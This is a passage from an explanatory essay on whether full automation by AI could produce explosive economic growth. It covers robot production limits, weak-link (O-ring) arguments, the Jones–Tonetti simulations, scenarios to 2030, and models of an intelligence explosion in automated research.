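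Some of the inputs are optimistic. The calculation assumes a robot body costs $30,000, but humanoid robots at the time cost in the low hundreds of thousands. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in the technical account it lengthens the second row's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Building an economy four times as large would also use up most of the remaining oil. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would give a doubling time of about 1.5 years, against 0.9 with fossil fuels. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the real cost would be higher.

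These rates also apply to an economy already arranged for growth, in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent in the United States. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Growth would speed up later, as the automated part came to make up most of the economy.

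Robot production data can help check growth forecasts for the early years of full automation. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought every suitable reducer in the world, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

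Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Binder's figure is higher, at tens of millions within a few years, partly because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, with no robots building robots. Their estimate therefore describes the start of an industrial explosion better than its later speed.

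*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers much faster peak growth possible. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week, so a doubling time of days or weeks is physically possible. This is a reason not to treat Binder's figures as a ceiling, but it is weak evidence about factories, because nobody knows how to make them grow the way organisms do.

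A reader of Binder's technical post asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Unmet demand is part of the answer. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, but that is only three or four doublings. Growth beyond that would need a different purpose, such as an arms race or construction on a scale nobody has yet wanted.

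### What GDP would show

Physical output could double every year without GDP doubling. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast the quantities of different goods and services are growing, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their money on manufactured goods, whose quantity doubles in a year, and the rest on services, which grow by 2 percent. GDP then grows by 11.8 percent. If manufactured goods become so cheap that they account for only 2 percent of spending, GDP growth drops to about 4 percent, even though the quantity of manufactured goods still doubles each year.

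New products make the figures even harder to interpret. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that GDP growth can slow even while productive capacity, by any common-sense definition, greatly accelerates. Binder avoids the problem by not converting physical output into GDP.

Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement problems are unlikely to hide explosive growth. They note that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. But this evidence concerns goods that statisticians leave out. Trammell's result holds even when statisticians count everything correctly, so a forecast of 30 percent GDP growth needs more support than a forecast that factories will multiply.

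### The historical record

Growth accelerated with industrialization, but output per person in the United States has since grown by close to 2 percent a year for about 150 years. People who expect explosive growth emphasize the earlier acceleration, while skeptics point out that electricity, cars and computers all arrived during those 150 years without pushing growth above its usual rate.

Davidson uses one feedback loop to explain why growth first accelerated and later became steady. In early farming societies, more output fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century because, as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children. Growth then depended on a slowly increasing number of researchers, whose discoveries became harder to make, and it settled at a steady rate. Full automation would restore the loop, with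 machines replacing the additional people. On this account, electricity and computers are poor comparisons for full automation because neither turned output into workers.

The explanation fits the broad outline, but economists disagree about how well it fits the details, and estimates of ancient output are unreliable. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that changes in institutions might explain some of the acceleration instead. Extrapolating from past growth has also gone badly wrong before. According to an Open Philanthropy essay, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a line to two thousand years of population data and, as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has fallen since.

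Davidson concludes only that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another acceleration. This seems right, whichever theory of past growth one accepts. The historical record gives much weaker support for annual growth of 30 percent. In the fastest catch-up growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, China sustained about 10 percent and briefly reached 15, even though it could copy technology already developed elsewhere.

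Economic growth had not begun to accelerate when Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in 2025. They write that economic data might show little sign of an acceleration beforehand if it came from a sudden advance in AI research.

### How much weight the objections carry

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why AI able to do most or all work might still not cause explosive growth. They judge five of them unlikely to prevent it:

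- governments restrict AI
- land, energy or some other input runs short
- automation takes many decades
- AI systems are too unreliable to use without supervision
- official statistics miss the growth

They consider the other four very unlikely to prevent it: research could prove harder than expected, people could insist on goods made by humans, AI could have effects similar to those of earlier technologies, or the economy could reach fundamental physical limits.

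On regulation, they compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government had given up by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep foreigners from using the machines, while a country that restricted AI would be limiting its own use. Binder's argument applies more directly. Any state that held back would become far poorer than a more permissive neighbor, so restrictions would last only if every country kept resisting the temptation to lift them.

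Erdil and Besiroglu use history to make a rough first estimate of how likely scarce inputs are to hold back growth. World growth rates rose about thirtyfold after the start of agriculture before slow population growth became a bottleneck. If bottlenecks appear about that often, there is a 40 percent chance of meeting another before the growth rate rises a further tenfold. They put the chance substantially lower, for two reasons. First, explosive growth in their model requires only that doubling all the inputs people can expand raises output by about 60 percent, and studies of existing economies suggest a larger increase. Second, replacing human workers with AI could produce explosive growth for some time even if other inputs later ran short.

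Slow automation may deserve more weight than Erdil and Besiroglu give it. Suppose full automation eventually makes the world 10,000 times richer. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is growth of about 12 percent a year. Even growth would stay below 30 percent a year only if the change took more than 35 years, and Erdil and Besiroglu regard 30 to 40 years as the slowest plausible pace. They reply that growth would be uneven, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks and so adds the most. Growth could therefore look disappointing until near the end. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that such bottlenecks would prevent growth from becoming explosive.

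Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. An AI workforce good at solving problems would help overcome several of the nine objections at once, so the objections are not independent. But these are the judgments of two researchers, and the models behind them describe economies that nobody has observed.

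Forecasts of modest growth mostly don't estimate the effects of full automation. The mainstream studies that Korinek and colleagues cite estimate that AI will add roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and Binder argues that predictions of this size implicitly assume that full automation will not happen. An economist who doubts that machines will be able to do every task can therefore accept the growth argument in full and still expect little change.

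*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, replaces the sudden switch to full automation with a gradual one. In the model, investment in chips, data centers and AI research increases the computing power available to train and run AI. This automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Expanding computing or ordinary capital quickly is costly. Users can add a resource in fixed supply, or make investors uncertain about how much computing power automation will require, which would tend to reduce investment.

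*GATE* leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which probably makes growth in the model too slow. It also ignores shortages of training data and does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so robots cannot lag behind software. These two simplifications probably make growth too fast. In the basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight makes every investment decision for the benefit of consumers. Real investors have to guess when automation will arrive, and they may build too few data centers or too many.

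## Why automating most tasks is different from automating all of them

If machines could do every task but one, and production depended on that one, the number of people available to do it would still limit output. Economists call a task a *weak link* when doing more of other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. Weak links are the main reason some economists expect AI to speed up growth only gradually, even though they accept that full automation could make growth explosive.

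### From O-rings to free software

Stanford economist Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in record cold and leaked. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product.

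Jones applies the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI made unlimited software free, the country would be only about 2 percent richer. People would still want houses, meals and medical care, and free software can increase the supply of those only by a limited amount.

Something similar has already happened with computing. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one.

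Income data fit this account. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its owners should have earned a growing share of income as it became more abundant. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence about those computers, but they needed people to direct them, so it is weaker evidence about AI that could also do the directing.

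### The arithmetic of partial automation

In an economy made up of identical tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, total output follows the same formula as the average speed of a journey. A 100-mile drive at 50 miles an hour takes two hours. If the driver could skip 90 of those miles instantly, the trip would take 12 minutes and the average speed would be ten times higher. It could not rise any further unless the driver also covered the last ten miles faster.

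In the same way, suppose machines make a share *b* of all tasks free, so that the economy has as much of them as it wants. If nobody moves to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

1/(1 − *b*)

If the displaced workers spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *b*) times as many workers as before. Output rises by that factor again, so the total effect is

1/(1 − *b*)²

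| Share of tasks made free | Output if nobody moves | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These gains are enormous, but they happen only once. An economy that went from no automation to 90 percent over 30 years, with workers moving to the remaining tasks, would grow by 16.6 percent a year. After that, growth would stop unless machines took over more tasks or people got better at the ones they still did. Automating the last few tasks also has a disproportionately large effect, since going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by as much as the first 90 percent did.

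The gains depend heavily on the elasticity σ. When σ is below one, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *b*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if no workers move, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they do. At an elasticity of 0.3, making 90 percent of tasks free raises output 2.7 times without movement and 27 times with it. At an elasticity of one or more, a single free task would make output unlimited, which is one reason to think the true elasticity is below one.

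Jones and Tonetti estimate the effect of automating all cognitive work using the version of the model in which workers don't move to other tasks. They assume that cognitive workers earn a third of GDP and that the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work is 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by slightly less than 20 percent. This estimate is low because it assumes that former cognitive workers, such as lawyers and accountants, all stay idle. If they all took up physical work and did it as well as existing physical workers, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

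In a similar calculation in Jones's published essay, AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The figure comes from Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. A gain that small implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 if no workers move to other tasks.

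Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 and note that some estimates based on occupations are above one.

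### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti measure how automation has affected American growth and project the pattern forward. In their model, either machines or people can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm that switches to machines when the two cost the same gains nothing at first, but it gains later because machines keep improving faster than people do. For example, a bakery that bought a mixer when it cost as much as kneading by hand would save money only once mixers got better or cheaper.

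Growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (rate at which machines improve − rate at which people improve)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as higher quality. In American private business, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital earned 35 percent of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplied by capital's share, this difference accounts for all of the growth and leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent a year.

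To get these figures, the researchers needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Official statistics do not record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle. They then had it estimate how far firms had automated each task at different dates. For private business as a whole, the average was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. By this measure, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

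The method also assumes that firms, on average, automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking.

They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950, but that firms could use them only for the tasks they had already automated by then. At least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. Further improvements to those machines would have added less and less, while people went on doing everything else at nearly the same pace. When the same scenario starts in 1987 for four industries, the loss ranges from 20 percent of productivity growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

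The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its inputs. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if it is 0.5, which implies that productivity would have declined without new automation. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation explained much of past growth.

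In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti themselves called these estimates the weak link in their results. They put machines' lead over people at 5 points or more across all sectors in that draft, then lowered it to 3 in the March version. The National Bureau of Economic Research published their study as a working paper in November.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research that improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They run one simulation in which machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

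| | Continuation of the past | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | Nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13 percent above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Income becomes infinite in the model because growth speeds up without limit, a result of equations that don't include land or energy. Jones and Tonetti emphasize how long this takes, about four decades even in their extreme case. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a faster version of the simulation, in which growth reaches 13 percent.

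The difference between the simulations comes from how strongly each gain leads to further gains. Jones and Tonetti approximate this feedback as

Φ ≈ [*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)]/*g*

where *p* is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks (0.5 percent), *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth of total output (3 percent). If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes. At the past automation rate of 1.7 percent a year Φ is just below 1, and at the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent it is about 2. A slightly higher rate than in the past would therefore be enough for an eventual explosion, although a very slow one. A lower elasticity reduces Φ, which is how weak links enter the formula.

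Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and in the third, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If past trends continue, average incomes in the three variants are almost identical for the next 75 years. After that, full automation makes growth explode, while growth in the economy with 3 percent human tasks slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. So for decades, it might be impossible to tell from growth statistics whether full automation was coming.

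Jones's view lies between the two simulations. The essay suggests that growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, notes that Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026. Anthropic approached Jones after the essay was finished.

### Three scenarios to 2030

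Jones also worked with Korinek and others on the Anthropic Institute's model of the years to 2030, which covers a much shorter period and allows for much faster automation. In the model, AI takes over or assists with a growing share of cognitive tasks, while people and existing machines continue to do the physical ones. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them.

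| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| Comparable forecasts | Acemoglu, OECD | Banks and consultancies in 2023 | Studies of growth driven by AGI |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Workers' share of income drops by 15 percentage points, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

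A rough check suggests that the extreme scenario is consistent with the idea of weak links. If cognitive workers earn a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, half of their work is worth a sixth. At an elasticity of 0.5, making a sixth of the economy's tasks free would raise output by 20 percent if no workers moved to other tasks and by 44 percent if they did. The scenario's 32 percent is between the two. Growth is fast because a one-time gain arrives within a few years, nearly all of it after 2027. The model stops at 2030, so it doesn't show whether growth would continue at that rate.

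Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

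### Five assumptions and a bet

Predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who work in AI. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They do not doubt the technology, and they say that an explosion in what AI can do is already under way. They also agree that standard growth theory permits double-digit rates. In their view, though, such rates would require all of the following:

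- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. This fails if they want other things too, such as messy jobs that resist automation, services that depend on a relationship, or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks and similar incidents do not destroy much of the economy's value.
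- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending is another form of the weak-link argument, because goods that take up little of people's spending add little to GDP growth. The assumption about cyberattacks is less common in growth economics, but Jones makes the related point that, because of weak links, AI's harms may arrive sooner than its benefits.

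Probably not all five assumptions are necessary. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no help from research, and Binder's factories could grow by about 26 percent a year without new technology beyond what automation itself requires. If people still do some of the work, keeping growth high for decades may require an explosion in technology, but a few years of double-digit growth seem possible without one. The assumptions about fast automation and continued spending are harder to drop.

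Moll has bet against growth this fast. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have together bet $60,000 that American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Moll has bet $40,000 that it won't, and Andrew Ho has bet $200,000 on Moll's side.

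At these stakes, betting on fast growth pays off on average if its probability is above 20 percent. That threshold is only a rough guide to either side's beliefs, because money might be worth less to the winners in a world that had suddenly become much richer. The bet also tests a more extreme prediction than the one Moll and Imas dispute. If growth reached 12 percent, Moll would win the money but would have been wrong about double-digit growth.

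### Replies to the weak-link argument

Human weak links hold back growth only until machines take them over, so their effect depends largely on how fast that happens. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which uses the *GATE* simulation, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The simulation includes weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, but automation happens within a few years.

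The simple economy of identical tasks shows why the speed of automation matters. If machines made 30 percent of its tasks free over five years and workers moved to the rest, output would grow by about 20 percent a year at an elasticity of 0.6. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, it would still grow by 11 percent a year. At the past rate of automation, machines would take over only about 8 percent of human tasks in five years. Assuming the tasks become free is generous, since a machine that has only just become cheaper than a worker saves little at first. Even so, severe weak links rule out double-digit growth only if automation is also slow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

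The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn many tasks. Earlier machines each did one kind of work, so every new task needed its own invention, and many awkward tasks were left to people. Data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show this change. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor instead expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Some weak links would remain, but they would mostly be things like energy rather than human labor.

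This disagreement is mainly about dates, as Bayesian Investor acknowledges. If general-purpose robots arrive around 2030, Jones's own model should also produce very fast growth. The 2030 date is the weakest part of the argument, because progress on tasks done at a computer does not guarantee similar progress in wiring houses. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the American defense research agency. Manufacturers would also have to build capable robots in huge numbers. The 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 could replace only a small fraction of the world's manual workers.

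Other critics object to how Jones and Tonetti built and calibrated the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that research in the model improves machines across all tasks at once. In reality, the worst bottleneck would offer the largest profits, so companies would direct research at it. This objection is serious because growth in the model is slow due to the tasks on which machines improve least. AI could also help remove bottlenecks, for instance by designing better robots. But the prospect of profit does not guarantee success, and people have kept doing some tasks for decades even though a machine that could do them would have been worth a great deal.

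Coey also notes that all ideas are alike in the model, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI much faster than it improves anything else. The model's estimate of research productivity also comes from decades when people did the research. AI might change that productivity by making it easier to find and combine earlier results, or by choosing better experiments. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for a break with the past by assuming the whole economy moves at the computer industry's pace, but they keep the same assumptions about how research works.

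Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow through investment. This would relieve the shortage of people, but only in tasks the digital workers could do. If they could do every task, the model would already predict explosive growth, so the suggestion mostly affects how soon that point arrives.

Finally, Coey questions the assumption that either a machine or a person does each task. Many people now work with AI on tasks that neither would do alone. If better AI makes people more productive at the bottleneck tasks themselves, those tasks hold the economy back less, even before any machine can do them unaided. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

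## What it would mean for AI to do all scientific research

An economy that automated all production but no research would still depend on human scientists for new technology. If AI did the research too, the pace of technological progress would depend on whether the number of AI researchers grew faster than discoveries became harder to make.

### The parts of research

Suppose a team wants a battery that charges faster and does not catch fire. Its work has six parts:

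| Part of research | In the search for a battery | What machines would have to do unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Decide whether to work on the electrolyte or the electrodes | Judge which problems matter and can be solved, and drop the ones that lead nowhere |
| Theory | Work out why some electrolytes burn | Form hypotheses and derive what follows from them |
| Design | Pick 20 compounds to test | Find the experiments that teach the most for their cost |
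| Physical experiment | Mix the compounds, build cells and charge them a thousand times | Handle samples, and build and repair the equipment |
| Checking | Repeat the best result in a second laboratory | Catch errors so reliably that no person has to look |
| Persuading others | Convince other chemists, a car maker and a safety regulator | Present evidence that people or other machines have good reason to act on |

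Theory and much of design need only computers. Experiments also need robots, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time. If a battery test requires a thousand charging cycles of an hour each, it takes about six weeks, no matter how clever the system that planned it. Where such experiments limit the pace of a project, better AI can speed it up only by making them quicker or unnecessary.

Persuasion depends partly on what people allow. A safety regulator might require a human expert to read the evidence, even if machines could judge it better. Full automation of research would then be feasible but not realized, and the time experts need to read the evidence would limit how quickly new batteries could be used in vehicles.

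Research on AI has the same six parts, but its experiments run on computers. AI could therefore take over all of it before anyone built a robot that could work in a chemistry laboratory.

### How research effort becomes new ideas

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*. A common version is

growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β)

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication, because people who work on the same problem at the same time partly repeat each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

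*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes technology improve about 1.7 times as fast. With β at 2.4, once the level of technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve about a fifth of their earlier growth rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort worldwide grew roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at about the same pace.

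For growth to stay steady, *S*^λ has to rise exactly as fast as *A*^β. This gives

growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort / β

If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress gradually slows toward zero. The human population can't supply 4 percent more researchers every year forever, but AI systems might be able to sustain that growth in research effort.

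### When AI research feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion," in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the simplest economic model of this process. AI does all the research on AI software, *A* is the efficiency of that software, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so

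*S* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of *A* = α*C*^λ*A*^(λ − β)

Now suppose nobody adds chips, so *C* is fixed. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and growth becomes explosive. If λ is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply, and growth fades. The difference between λ and β also determines how quickly growth explodes or fades. For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and efficiency takes one year to double for the first time.

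| β | Second doubling takes | First ten doublings take | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 5.2 years | Efficiency becomes infinite after 6.3 years |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 10 years | Growth stays steady |
| 1 | 14 months | 25 years | Growth keeps slowing |

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Forethought, 2025) expresses the same condition in terms of *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent so far doubles. In this model, *r* equals λ/β, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Past efficiency gains suggest an *r* of about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. One estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for new abilities and a shortage of computing power for experiments.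 The research group Forethought concludes that software improvements alone have about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress.

That range includes both progress that quickly slows and progress that accelerates explosively. The economy-wide values of 0.75 and 2.4 would give an *r* of only 0.3, so software would have to be much easier to improve than technology in general for progress to explode on a fixed stock of chips. Even if *r* starts above 1, it will fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, and acceleration will end.

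Nobody expects infinite efficiency either. If a model reaches an infinite value, which mathematicians call a *singularity*, on some date, it must have stopped describing reality by then. Ord shows that a singularity also requires the *generation time*, the time AI takes to produce its successor, to shrink toward zero. If every new system needs at least three months of training and testing, only 40 generations fit into ten years, and 40 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

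Growth could still be explosive without a singularity. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability, *A*, grows at the rate *A* log *A*. Starting from 10, capability reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 25 million after two, but it never becomes infinite.

### Feedback between fields of research

AI could improve more than software. Davidson and colleagues model research as an *innovation network*, in which progress and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

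Progress in two fields can therefore accelerate when they advance together, even if it would slow down in each field alone. Forethought's note, which draws on mathematics by two of the model's creators, suggests adding the *r* values. Suppose doubling research effort makes software double 0.7 times and chips double 0.5 times. The number of AI researchers is the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, and progress accelerates because this is more than once. Forethought thinks *r* for chip technology is about 4, although chips may be approaching the limits of current designs. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at around 90 percent if robots also build the chip factories. These are rough guesses from early 2025, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

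Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. An explosion might therefore start long before machines could do all of science, because software research needs no robots. But the simulation extends recent trends far beyond the conditions that produced them, and six years leaves little time for the delays that Ord describes. The result is better evidence that partial automation can be enough for an explosion than for any particular date.

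### Why growth might be fast but not explosive

Restrepo also lets machines do all scientific work, but finds no explosion. In the long run,

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Restrepo's model has no duplication, so λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for that case. If computing power grew by 30 percent a year, output would grow by about 40 percent a year, with 30 points coming from more computing in production and 10 from better technology. This growth could continue even if the population shrank, but it would not accelerate.

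Much of the disagreement with Davidson and colleagues comes from two assumptions Restrepo makes. The first is that computing power grows at a constant rate, regardless of how rich the economy becomes or how good its chip designers are. The second is that the computing needed to replace a person settles at a fixed level, so AI can't keep making itself more efficient. Without these two feedback loops, steady growth is the only possible result. Restrepo's model shows that automating science doesn't cause explosive growth by itself, and it would describe the world well if something held the growth of computing power to a constant rate.

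Even if the feedback loops operate, progress could be limited by how much research can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual idea production function is unrealistic because it lets technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

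Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets many researchers work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of two quantities, the effort available and the effort that the technology can absorb. There are three possible outcomes:

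- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

AI research has bottlenecks of this kind. Training runs include calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten the wait. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

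AI systems that do research would also have advantages over people. They can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of training, so replacing people with them could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. They can become smarter as well as more numerous. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly disputes forecasts of when it will happen. Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. One way to find out would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and time limit, and see at what size adding agents stops helping.

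### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, even without a singularity, AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. If the century after 1925 had happened at that speed, people would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

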